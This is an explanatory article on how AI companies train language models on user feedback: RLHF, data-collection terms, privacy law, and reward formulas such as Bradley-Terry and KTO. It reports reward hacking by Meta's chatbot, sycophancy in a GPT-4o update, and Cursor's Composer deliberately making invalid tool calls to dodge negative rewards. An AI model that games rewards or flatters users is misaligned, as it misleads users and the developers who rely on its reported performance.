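# Training AI systems on feedback from their users: effects on capability and oversight

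## What is user feedback, and how do language models learn from it?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text in reply to text. ChatGPT, Claude and most coding assistants run on one. User feedback is any sign, from a person using a deployed product, of how good the model's output was, such as clicking a thumbs-up, deleting a line of suggested code or typing "no, that's wrong". The companies behind these products can see this feedback, and they use some of it in training. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers the model Claude Opus 5, lists chats that users report through thumbs and feedback buttons among the data the company may train on.

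### From raw text to a chatbot

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model repeatedly predicts the next token in an enormous body of text. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark, and the text for Claude Opus 5 contained more than ten trillion of them. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the model's parameters, which are its internal numbers, to make the correct tokens slightly more probable. Anthropic compares the result to a sophisticated autocomplete. The model has learned a good deal of grammar, facts and programming, but it has no particular tendency to do what anyone asks. When OpenAI's GPT-3 was given a request in French for a short story about a frog who travels in time to ancient Greece, it produced more writing assignments of the same sort, which is a reasonable prediction of what would follow such a request on a web page.

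Fine-tuning on example answers corrects this. People write good answers to a sample of prompts (the text users enter), and the model is trained to predict those answers token by token, just as it was with web pages. However, this method penalises an invented fact no more heavily than a synonym the writer didn't use, and the model imitates the poor examples along with the good ones.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates its own answers, each answer receives a numerical reward, and the training program makes highly rewarded answers more likely. No team of people could score every answer in a long training run, so developers usually train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how people would rate an answer. The reward model learns from a limited number of human ratings, and its scores serve as the rewards.

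*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) applied this method to summaries of Reddit posts. Hired raters read a post with two summaries and picked the better one, about 65,000 times. The reward model learned to give the chosen summary the higher score. RL then trained the summarising model to write summaries that scored well, with a penalty for straying too far from its starting point, because a reward model is unreliable on text unlike any it has seen. Raters preferred the resulting summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time. Summaries from a model ten times larger, which had only imitated examples, were preferred 43% of the time, so people's choices evidently carried information that their example summaries lacked.

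A reward is only a proxy for what the designers want, so a model can learn to get a high reward in a way they did not intend, without doing the task better. This is called reward hacking. For example, a chatbot that Meta rewarded for attracting heart reactions started signing off with "Bye! Sending Love!"

### InstructGPT, a mixed case

OpenAI combined the three stages in InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT in detail. Most of the questions came from users, but only hired people judged the answers.

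The prompts came mostly from customers trying out earlier versions on the Playground, a web page for experimenting with OpenAI's models, where they repeatedly saw a notice that their data might be used for training. Customers wrote all 31,144 training prompts for the RL stage and about 80% of the 33,207 for the reward model. For the stage of example answers, however, contractors wrote nearly nine in ten of the prompts themselves, partly because few people were sending GPT-3 plain instructions at the time.

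The verdicts came from about 40 contractors, whom OpenAI had screened for their handling of sensitive material and their agreement with its researchers. For each prompt, a contractor ranked four to nine answers, which yielded 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons. After training with this feedback, raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. They preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 85% of the time.

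The raters who judged the finished model were also contractors, not the customers who had asked the questions. Ouyang and colleagues brought in new raters who had produced no training data and found much the same preferences, but these raters came from the same suppliers, so the result is only weak evidence of what customers preferred. The researchers listed several parties whose wishes had shaped the model: the contractors, the researchers who wrote the contractors' instructions, and the customers who chose what to ask. When asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could accurately predict it. The researchers suspected that such hedging arose partly because they had told raters to reward humility about what one knows.

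### Paid annotators and users

A paid annotator is someone a company hires to write or rate model outputs under written guidelines. InstructGPT's annotators were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. According to bianet's *Humans in the machine*, agencies such as Mercor now recruit programmers, lawyers and investment bankers, and an AI avatar interviews the applicants on video. Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a Swedish survey of pay in the field, gives an average of $31 an hour, with $12 to $25 for simple tasks and $75 to $200 for licensed professionals. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* relays a Bloomberg report of offers at that rate to civil rights attorneys. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* estimates that a developer who wants to use such data well can expect to spend hundreds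 of thousands of dollars, or millions.

Users are whoever opens the product, and nobody screens them or tells them what a good answer looks like. Their ratings cost the company almost nothing, since it is running the product anyway, but few users give them. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that about one in a thousand messages from Meta's chatbot received a heart.

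Annotators and users also know different things. An annotator may know the subject better than the user and has at least some paid time to check an answer (though one worker told bianet that a client had slashed the time for each task and withheld pay for overruns). But the annotator has to guess what the user wanted. InstructGPT's contractors could not see where a prompt came from or what the answer was for. The user knows both, and often knows whether the code ran or the letter struck the right tone. But the user may not be able to tell a sound medical explanation from one that is merely plausible.

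In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) took 1,000 real user complaints and had two models revise the answers that prompted them, once with the complaint visible and once without. The larger model resolved the issue in 89% of cases with the complaint and 70% without it, and the smaller model in 53% and 26%. These figures should be discounted somewhat, because the automated judge scored whether the revision addressed the complaint, which gave an advantage to a model that had read it, and the judge's verdicts agreed only weakly with a human check. A nother experiment gave cleaner evidence. The researchers planted known errors in good answers and had a model play the complaining user. With this feedback, success rose from 86% to 96% for the larger model and from 43% to 78% for the smaller, and the judge agreed well with the human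 check. Neither experiment involved training, since the models only read the feedback and tried again, but the results suggest that users' remarks contain information that a model tends to miss when it rereads its own work.

Some of that information applies only to the user who gave it. By an automated count, 48% of the complaints in the real conversations would apply to anyone asking the same question. The rest depended on the user's taste or circumstances, as when someone asks for a pasta recipe and only afterwards mentions wanting a vegan one.

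User feedback also differs from contractor feedback in how much the model knows about the rater. InstructGPT's contractors graded replies to strangers, and the model had no information about the contractors. A chatbot answers the person who may rate it, and it can draw on the conversation so far and, in some products, on stored notes from earlier chats, which companies call memory. It can therefore fit its answer to that person, which is helpful when a beginner needs simpler words but harmful when a user holds a false belief and would rather keep it. This harm is called sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear even when that is inaccurate or against their interests. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that memory sometimes made ChatGPT's sycophancy worse, though the company had no evidence that it did so broadly.

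Finally, annotators usually compare two answers to the same question, while users usually rate one answer on its own. In a comparison, only the answers can explain the annotator's choice. A single thumbs-up also depends on the user's mood and the type of task. Hearts on Meta's chatbot clustered in emotional conversations, recommendations and personal writing, and users often left them as a friendly way to say goodbye, so an accurate answer about tax law was probably less likely to get one. ChatGPT does sometimes show users two answers and ask which they prefer, as *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) illustrates.

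In an early ranking, the Interconnects newsletter's *RLHF, 'online' ML systems, and RL going mainstream* placed paid feedback above feedback from ordinary product use for quality and below it for quantity. The quality ranking holds up as a rule of thumb for care and consistency, but it is less convincing for relevance, where users have the advantage. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) treats it as an open question whether workers' preferences carry over to the people who later use the model.

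### Ratings, actions and replies

User feedback comes in three kinds. Explicit feedback is a deliberate rating, such as the heart a user of Meta's chatbot can add to a message by pressing and holding it. Behavioural feedback is what users do with an output, such as accepting or deleting a suggested line of code. Conversational feedback is what users say next, for example "you forgot the second half of my question".

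Explicit ratings are the easiest kind of feedback to interpret, but also the scarcest. Behaviour is plentiful because every user produces it, but it is ambiguous. A person who closes the chat may have found the answer or given up. Companies can check one kind of feedback against another. Han and colleagues found that when the share of hearts on a user's first day was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. This makes hearts a fair predictor of whether people come back, but it does not establish that the chatbot served them well.

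Users' replies are the most informative kind of feedback, but someone has to interpret them. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) divides them into praise and four kinds of dissatisfaction: the user repeats or rephrases the request, points out an error, points out an error and explains how to fix it, or asks for something that was missing. A reply that explains how to fix an error is more useful to a developer than one that only points it out. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) uses the same categories but reaches a less favorable conclusion, finding such replies useful for understanding users but noisy as training data.

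User feedback is noisy partly because users can be unfair. To account for this, *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes a method for collecting professional developers' remarks to a coding assistant in which a model records whether each remark was positive or negative and whether it was reasonable. If the assistant did exactly what the developer asked and the developer complained anyway, the model labels the remark negative and unreasonable. Doubtful cases count as neutral.

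### Imitation, reward and measurement

A company can use this material in three ways. The simplest is to have the model imitate it. If a conversation ended with a satisfied user, or a user corrected the model's answer by hand, the company can add the good version to the example answers for the next round of fine-tuning.

Developers also use feedback as a reward in reinforcement learning. Meta trained a reward model to predict how likely an answer was to receive a heart, and used its score alongside separate scores for helpfulness and safety. For an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the rewards. It withdrew the update within days because the model was sycophantic.

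Companies can also use feedback to decide which version of a model to release. The standard method is the A/B test, in which a company randomly gives users different versions and compares their reactions. Before a release, OpenAI runs small A/B tests and looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between paired answers, and patterns of use. Meta found that it could predict the results of such tests. Across ten versions of its chatbot, the average score from the heart-predicting model had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users. Han and colleagues therefore recommend using the score when deciding whether to release a model, as long as developers also check accuracy, safety and similar qualities.

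Even if nobody trains on user ratings, they still shape models when developers use them to choose which one to release. Suppose a developer builds four candidate models without any user data, and they differ slightly in how much they flatter. The developer releases the one that users rate highest and builds the next four from it. After several rounds, the product will have drifted towards whatever earns good ratings, including flattery. This selection is less precise than RL because it can only choose among the existing differences between a few candidates. Still, a company could truthfully say that it never trains on user ratings even though those ratings had influenced its models for years.

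### Capability and oversight

Capability is how well a model can do tasks. Oversight is people's ability to find out what a model does, judge it accurately and correct it. User feedback might improve either, and a single complaint can improve both. Suppose a coding assistant writes a command to delete inactive accounts from a database but omits the condition that limits it to inactive ones, so the command would delete every account. A user notices and complains. If the company trains on the complaint, the next model may write the command properly, which is a gain in capability. If an engineer reads the complaint, searches for similar cases and discovers that the model habitually omits such conditions, that is a gain in oversight, because people can now act on a flaw they did not know about.

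If the user does not notice the fault, likes the tidy explanation and clicks the thumbs-up, training on that click rewards the fault, and the click counts as satisfaction in the developer's statistics. Stiennon and colleagues expected in 2020 that mistakes would become subtler as systems grew more powerful. If they were right, this kind of mistaken approval should become more common.

OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) presents InstructGPT's training on human judgements roughly as a way of mostly steering abilities the model already had, because the procedure used less than 2% of the computing power and data of pretraining and so could teach the model little that was new. But for a customer who could not previously get GPT-3 to follow an instruction, an ability that had become usable was little different from a new one. Whether user feedback mainly improves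 capability, helps oversight or teaches models to please depends on how much users notice, and on whether anyone at the company reads what they report or only trains on it.

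## What do AI companies collect from their users, and on what terms?

By late 2026, the companies behind the best-known chatbots and coding assistants were training on individual users' conversations by default. Most let these users opt out, and they usually excluded business customers' conversations.

*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that six American developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) all appeared to train on users' chats by default. The evidence is weakest for Amazon, whose written policies did not mention AI training, so the researchers relied on a notice inside its chatbot, Nova. They gathered 28 documents across the six companies, starting from each one's main privacy policy as of May 2025 and following links and sign-up screens to the rest. They coded the documents by hand, using categories drawn mainly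 from California's consumer privacy law.

The study covers what companies disclose, which may differ from what they do. Only Anthropic's and Google's documents explicitly listed user feedback as training data. OpenAI's either omitted it or were ambiguous about it, although the company had trained GPT-4o on user ratings that spring. The terms were also hard to find, with OpenAI's spread across six documents.

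### The current terms

The table gives the terms for personal accounts. The terms for the first four products come mainly from OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* and GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service*. The rest come mainly from a consumer guide, Engadget's *How to stop AI companies from training on your data*. Microsoft Copilot is a general chatbot, while GitHub Copilot is a coding assistant from GitHub, a Microsoft company. Grok is SpaceXAI's chatbot, and its setting is on the social network X. A dash marks a retention period that Engadget does not give.

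| Product and plans | Trains by default? | How to refuse | How long the company keeps chats | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro | Yes | Turn off "Improve the model for everyone" | Until the user deletes them, then usually up to 30 days | OpenAI |
| Claude Free, Pro, Max | Yes, after a choice at sign-up | Turn off the model improvement setting | Up to 5 years with training on, 30 days with it off | Anthropic |
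| Gemini, personal accounts | Yes | Turn off "Keep activity" | 18 months unless changed; up to 3 years if a reviewer reads the chat; 72 hours with the setting off | Google |
| GitHub Copilot Free, Pro, Pro+ | Yes | Opt out under "Privacy" | No period announced | GitHub |
| Microsoft Copilot, personal accounts | Yes for text, no for voice | Turn off "Training on conversation activity" | – | Engadget |
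| Meta AI | Yes | No way in the US; objection form in the EU and UK | As long as Meta needs them (2025 terms) | Engadget; King and colleagues |
| Grok | Yes, with public posts on X | Turn off data sharing on X | – | Engadget |

These terms cover more than typed text. OpenAI may train on files and images that users add to a conversation. Google also trains on them, but it excludes audio and video from live conversations unless the user agrees.

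Opt-outs also differ in whether they cover earlier conversations. OpenAI's covers new conversations. Engadget reports that companies can generally still train on old chats after a user opts out, but Anthropic promises to exclude earlier chats from future training as well. It cannot remove them from models it has already trained, and it does not remove them from training runs in progress.

### Two changes of default

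Until August 2025, Anthropic trained on a consumer's chats only if that person had explicitly opted in. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), published on 28 August, ended that rule for Free, Pro and Max accounts, including their use of its coding tool, Claude Code. Existing users saw a pop-up with the new terms and a training setting. They initially had until 28 September to decide, but Anthropic later moved the deadline to 8 October (Anthropic, *Updates to our Privacy Policy*). After that date, they had to choose a setting to keep using Claude.

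Anthropic described the change as giving users a choice. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025), written for a project that tracks companies' terms, classed it as a move from opt-in to opt-out. Both descriptions are fair, because Anthropic asked every user, but a user who accepted the terms without changing the setting had agreed to training.

The same update lengthened retention from 30 days to five years for users who allow training. The change applies to new chats and to old ones that a user resumes. Anthropic may use the entire conversation, so someone who asks one more question in a year-old chat about a divorce may bring the whole chat under the new terms. Anthropic uses automated tools to filter or obscure sensitive details, and it excludes deleted chats from future training.

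GitHub made a similar change for individual Copilot plans on 24 April 2026. It had already trained on data from Microsoft employees, and it cited the results as a reason to include customers. GitHub may now collect all three kinds of user feedback: thumbs ratings, chats with the assistant, and the suggestions that a developer accepted or modified. It may also collect the code around the cursor, comments, file names, the project's structure and how the developer navigates it, so it can see much of the context in which the developer judged a suggestion.

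GitHub does not train on private repositories (a developer's stored projects) "at rest", meaning the code stored on its servers. But when a developer uses Copilot in a private project, GitHub may train on the snippets Copilot reads to make suggestions, unless the developer has opted out. Developers who had already refused to let GitHub collect this data for product improvement did not have to opt out again. GitHub may share the data with Microsoft, which must respect the same opt-outs, but not with outside model developers.

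### What a rating does after an opt-out

Users who have opted out of training can make a conversation available for it by rating a single answer. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on the entire conversation if an opted-out user gives an answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Under a similar term in *Is my data used for model training?*, Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years, removes the link to the user's identity before using it, and may train on it.

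If a user sends feedback while "Keep activity" is off, Google collects that person's chats from the last 24 hours, including any uploads and connected-app material they contain. Trained staff review the feedback, and Google may keep it with the related chats for up to three years.

Developers need the context because a thumbs-down is almost useless without the question and answer. But the click looks like a comment on one answer, and a user could easily fail to realise that it shares the whole conversation up to that point. From people who have opted out, the company receives only the conversations they rated, so its data leaves out the uneventful ones that make up most of their use.

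Companies make other exceptions for safety work. Anthropic may use conversations that its systems flag for safety review to train the models its safeguards team uses to detect misuse, even when the user has refused permission to train on their data. OpenAI gives approved users access for sensitive security work through a programme that includes Daybreak, and it may use content from Daybreak sessions to strengthen its safeguards against cyber misuse. These exceptions help oversight more directly than the general permission to train does, but they mainly help companies oversee what users do with the models.

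### Who is missing from the data

AI companies train on individual users' data by default, even when those users pay. Anthropic's change covered its Max plan as well as the free one, and GitHub's covered Pro+. By contrast, OpenAI's default excludes data from its products for organizations (ChatGPT Business, Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare) and from its API, which other companies use to build its models into their own software. Anthropic excludes its work, government and education products and its API. According to OKdiario's *Esto es lo que pasa con tus datos*, a Spanish overview, Microsoft does not train its underlying models on Copilot chats from work accounts.

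King and colleagues call this a two-tiered system in which paying customers have privacy by default. That is true of organisations, but a freelance programmer who pays for GitHub Copilot Pro has to opt out just as a free user does.

Ratings can also create exceptions to the terms for commercial products. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for training*, a thumbs rating on these products lets the company store the whole conversation for up to five years and possibly train on it. For OpenAI's API customers, the account owner must switch on feedback sharing before members see a thumbs-down button in the Playground, where most of InstructGPT's prompts came from.

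The resulting sample is skewed towards people acting for themselves, and employers' rules increase the skew. Washington State University's *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy* bars staff from using personal Copilot plans on university code unless they have disabled training and obtained written approval. Some professional work still enters the sample. According to OKdiario, Samsung engineers pasted internal source code into ChatGPT in 2023, and the Dutch data protection authority has received reports of employees sharing customers' or patients' data with chatbots.

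People who opt out are probably not a random sample of users. Those who handle confidential material have more reason to refuse, and those who understand the settings are more able to. A developer that relies on data from the remaining users will therefore probably see more of its model's work on homework and hobby projects than on a hospital's records or a bank's software. This is a drawback for both capability and oversight, because professional users can often judge specialised answers better and faults in their work can have serious consequences. Business customers can still report such faults directly.

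Companies also differ in how they treat young users. In 2025, Microsoft did not train on data from logged-in users under 18, Anthropic did not allow users under 18, and Google trained on teenagers' chats only if they opted in. Amazon, Meta and OpenAI accepted users from age 13 but did not explain how they handled teenagers' data, so King and colleagues inferred that these companies probably trained on it by default.

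### What users expect

*Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues) surveyed 300 ChatGPT users in the United States in 2025. About 82% considered chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive, more than said the same of the contents of emails. Yet 47% had discussed health or wellness with ChatGPT, and 35% had discussed their finances.

Each participant also read 30 short scenarios in which someone shared their ChatGPT conversations. The scenarios varied randomly in seven details, including the recipient, the purpose, whether the user had agreed and whether personal information had been removed. Participants rated how appropriate each use was. Neither the recipient nor the purpose made a detectable difference to the ratings. Participants rated training future AI models about as appropriate as personalising advertisements, and sharing with a big technology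 company about as appropriate as sharing with a hospital.

Safeguards had only a small effect. Collecting the data without telling the user lowered the rating by about 4 points on a 100-point scale, and leaving in personal information lowered it by 2. Users who were merely informed rated the sharing about as highly as users who were asked first, so although Tran and colleagues emphasise informed consent, their results support notice more clearly than permission. Even with consent, anonymity and personal details removed, the reference scenario scored only about 41, on the disapproving side of the scale. Participants were more willing to let a chatbot use their past chats in return for more personal answers, rating this 63 on average. The sample came from an online panel and had a higher proportion of men, Democrats and graduates than the country as a whole, and people may react differently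 to a real pop-up than to a scenario.

If notice is what matters, Anthropic's pop-up is better than a revised policy that hardly anyone reads, because users are more likely to see the default. Stanford University's *Study exposes privacy risks of AI chatbot conversations* lists the Stanford researchers' recommendations, which go further and include training only on the chats of people who opt in and filtering out personal information by default.

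### Legal limits

The United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law. California's law, the broadest in any state, gives residents rights such as deleting their data and limiting the use of sensitive information, but it does not ban companies from collecting personal data.

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company to have a legal basis for using personal data. Consent is one basis, and another is "legitimate interest", which allows a company to use data without asking, provided that people's rights do not outweigh its reasons. Google and GitHub both rely on legitimate interest to develop their AI models with user data, although Google asks for consent to use voice and live recordings. People can object when a company uses their data on this basis. As with an opt-out, they have to act first, but the company must give them the option, which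 is why Meta has an objection form for Europeans and nothing comparable for Americans.

The main attempt to punish a chatbot developer under these rules has failed so far. In December 2024 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI. ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations* reported that one ground was that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on users' personal data without an adequate legal basis. On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the decision because the Garante no longer had jurisdiction. Under the GDPR, a company established in one EU country answers mainly to that country's regulator for cross-border data use. The Irish regulator had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary in February 2024, nine months before the Garante's decision. The Garante argued that it could still punish violations completed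 before then, but the court held that any case without a final decision had to move to Ireland.

The court did not rule on whether the training was lawful. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), a law firm's commentary, predicts that the Irish regulator will take up the allegations. For now, the judgment leaves little enforcement in place, because the annulled fine was the only one of its kind, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026).

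China considered a stricter rule for companion chatbots and other services that imitate human personality. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a draft that would have required providers to get each user's separate consent before training on that user's interactions. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* predicted that this would make such data almost impossible to obtain. The authorities adopted the final measures on 10 April 2026, effective 15 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Humanized Interactive Services of Artificial Intelligence*. It is uncertain whether the final text kept the separate-consent requirement. As GMT8 Press summarises it, the text restricts providers from supplying interaction data to others without explicit consent, but a company can train its own model on its users'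 chats without supplying them to anyone else.

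## How does a click or a reply become a training signal?

A company that trains on user feedback works in a cycle. It logs exchanges, attaches a signal to each (a click, an edit, a reply) and cleans the data. It then fits a reward model to the signals, or converts them into labels that the language model can learn from directly. After training, it tests the new model, releases it and starts logging again. At each step engineers make choices that users never see, and some of these choices affect the finished model as much as the feedback does.

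### From the log to a labelled example

A log entry holds the conversation so far, the model's answer and whatever the user did next. Han and colleagues saved up to ten turns of conversation for each answer from Meta's chatbot, and labeled the answer 1 if the user left a heart and 0 if not. The answers labeled 0 include some that users disliked and many more that users were content with but did not mark.

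A user's action has to be converted into a number before a model can be trained on it, and the choice of numbers affects how the model learns to behave. The code editor Cursor has a model called Tab, which suggests the developer's next edit. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) gives a simplified version of its reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for suggesting nothing. If a developer would accept a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for showing it is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), which equals p − 0.25. Showing a suggestion is therefore better than showing nothing only when the chance of acceptance exceeds 25%. With rewards of 0.5 and −0.5, the threshold would be 50%, and the same clicks would train the model to make fewer suggestions.

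Cleaning the data also changes the reward. Cursor's coding agent, Composer, reads files and runs commands by calling software tools. The engineers at first discarded every example with an invalid call. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Composer then learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because those attempts never earned a negative reward. The engineers fixed this by keeping the examples with invalid calls and counting them as failures.

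### A choice between two answers

When a user or an annotator picks the better of two answers, developers usually fit a reward model with the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

Here x is the prompt, including any earlier conversation, and r(x, A) is the reward model's score for answer A. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%.

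To fit the scores, the training program lowers the average of the following loss over all comparisons:

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

The loss is 0.13 if the reward model scores the chosen answer two points above the rejected one, and 2.13 if it scores it two points below. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding five points to both doesn't change it. Comparisons can therefore show that one answer is better than another, but not that either is good.

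The language model then trains against these scores. As Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, set it out, the aim is to maximise the average of

r(x, y) − β · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

over prompts x and answers y that the model itself writes. π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives answer y, and π_ref(y|x) is the probability under the reference model, normally a copy from before this round of training. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the new model has moved from the old. β sets the price of moving. At β = 0.1, an answer that has become 100 times as likely as before costs 0.46 points of reward, so the model adopts it only if the reward model values it by more than that. Stiennon and colleagues used this KL penalty to keep their summarising model where its reward model was reliable.

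Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) does not use a separate reward model. It replaces the reward r(x, y) in the Bradley-Terry loss with β · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)), so each comparison adjusts the language model directly.

### Single ratings and rare hearts

A heart on a single answer has no partner for comparison. Developers can instead train a classifier, a model that estimates the probability of a heart, with the cross-entropy loss:

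loss = −[h · log s + (1 − h) · log(1 − s)]

The label h is 1 if the user left a heart and 0 otherwise, and s is the classifier's estimate of the probability that h is 1. An estimate of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 if the user left a heart and 2.30 if they did not.

Training the classifier on raw data would work badly because hearts are so rare. At one heart per 1,000 answers, about 61% of random batches of 500 examples would contain none, and a classifier could score fairly well by giving every answer a 0.1% chance of a heart. Han and colleagues therefore raised the share of hearts to one in ten in a training set of a million examples.

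This distorts the estimates by a known amount. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. The true odds of a heart are 1 to 999, the odds in the training set are 1 to 9, and 999/9 = 111. If the developer sampled hearts and non-hearts at random, a well-fitted classifier inflates the odds of every answer 111 times. To recover the true chance:

true chance = s / (s + 111 · (1 − s))

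| Classifier's score | True chance of a heart |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.9% |
| 0.9 | 7.5% |

The ranking of answers stays the same, because a higher score always corresponds to a higher true chance of a heart. That is enough for some kinds of training, such as Meta's procedure, which sampled four candidate answers to a prompt and trained on the one with the highest score. But the scores are no longer calibrated, meaning that they don't match actual frequencies. Anyone who reads a score of 0.5 as "half of users will leave a heart" overestimates the share by a factor of 56.

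In advertising, the error would cost money. *Practical Lessons from Predicting Clicks on Ads at Facebook* (2014) explains that advertisers bid and pay for responses such as clicks. The expected income from showing an ad is roughly the bid times the chance of a click, so a platform that skipped the correction would misprice its ads.

Average scores are also less reliable than rankings. If one chatbot gives two answers that both score 0.5, and another gives answers that score 0.9 and 0.05, the first has the higher average score. But after correction, its average chance of a heart is 0.9%, compared with 3.8% for the second. Meta compared versions of its chatbot by average score, and the close match with live results suggests that the problem was small there. It could be larger for a model whose answers a few users love and the rest are indifferent to.

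### Thumbs up or down, without pairs

Most thumbs ratings apply to a single answer, so they do not fit the Bradley-Terry formula. Ethayarajh and colleagues devised Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which trains the language model directly on single answers marked good or bad. The method is based on Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory, in which people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point.

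KTO needs two quantities. The first, r = log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)), is how much more likely the rated answer has become since training began. The second is the reference point, z₀, which is the KL divergence between the new model and the old, or how much more likely the model's own answers have become on average. The losses are:

thumbs-up: loss = λ_D · [1 − σ(β(r − z₀))]

thumbs-down: loss = λ_U · [1 − σ(β(z₀ − r))]

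λ_D and λ_U are the weights on desirable and undesirable examples. β controls how quickly the loss levels off, and as in the earlier formulas it affects how far the model drifts.

At the start r and z₀ are both zero, so with both weights at 1 every example has a loss of 0.5. Suppose β = 0.1, training has raised r to 20 for a long answer that a user liked, and z₀ is 5. The loss for that answer is then 0.18. If a crude shift in the model had also raised z₀ to 20, the loss would still be 0.5. To reduce the loss, the model has to learn what distinguishes the liked answer, so that r rises more than z₀.

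Computing z₀ exactly would require generating new answers throughout training, which is slow. Ethayarajh and colleagues instead match each prompt in a small batch with the answer to the next prompt, average the log ratios of these mismatched pairs, and replace a negative result with zero. They acknowledge that this estimate is biased, but it takes little compute. Removing the reference point lowered the score on a test of school mathematics by four percentage points.

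Product data is usually lopsided, and the weights can correct for that. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing them so that λ_D times the number of good examples is 1 to 1.5 times as large as λ_U times the number of bad ones. With one thumbs-up for every ten thumbs-downs, λ_U would be 1 and λ_D between 10 and 15. In one experiment, they discarded 90% of the good examples, and a 7-billion-parameter Llama model trained with KTO on the remaining data still did better than one trained with DPO on the full set. This is evidence that KTO can handle imbalance, but the data came from public research collections, so the experiment didn't test the other peculiarities of data from a live product.

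KTO probably copes with some of the noise in user feedback. Because σ flattens out at both ends, an example whose reward r is very far from the reference point z₀ hardly changes the model. A thumbs-up on an answer to which the model now assigns a very low probability may well be accidental, and KTO nearly ignores it, but it also nearly ignores a correct but difficult example with a similarly low probability. Where users disagree about the same prompt, KTO with equal weights moves the model towards the majority's choice, which is sensible if the minority clicked carelessly but unfair if they had a different need.

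The psychology matters less to KTO than the name suggests. In Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, the median person weighted losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains, but KTO's default weights are equal. Ethayarajh and colleagues also concede that people almost certainly don't value text according to a curve drawn from monetary gambles. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) shows that when KTO trains a simple yes-or-no classifier, it becomes a variant of logistic regression, closely related to the cross-entropy training above. KTO therefore has the advantages of a robust classifier that doesn't need paired responses.

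### Reading a label out of a reply

Developers have another language model categorize replies such as "that's not what I asked", because these replies don't include a numerical rating. Two projects did this with WildChat, a public collection of conversations between users and ChatGPT.

In *WildFeedback*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 definitions of nine kinds of satisfaction and nine of dissatisfaction. Satisfaction includes gratitude, praise and following the model's advice, while dissatisfaction includes factual errors, requests for revision and complaints about style. About 12.8% of the 148,715 multi-turn conversations contained such feedback, with 27,711 dissatisfied user replies and 8,186 satisfied ones. Some of the categories are doubtful evidence about the quality of the model's answer. For example, "unrealistic expectation" covers users who refuse to accept what the model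 cannot do, and an answer that tells them about such a limit is probably not at fault.

Shi and colleagues compared GPT-4's labels with those of human experts using Cohen's kappa, on which 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.69 for satisfaction and 0.50 for dissatisfaction, similar to human performance. Complaints, which supply most of the data, are therefore harder to label than expressions of satisfaction.

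Suppose a user asks for a summary of a report, receives eight paragraphs and replies "shorter, in bullet points". GPT-4 labels the reply as dissatisfied and summarises it as a preference for brief summaries in bullet points. The conversation up to the criticised answer becomes the prompt, and the eight paragraphs become the rejected answer. GPT-4 then writes the preferred answer, with the user's preference and a reminder to be safe in its instructions. DPO trains on pairs like this one, and Shi and colleagues made 20,281 of them.

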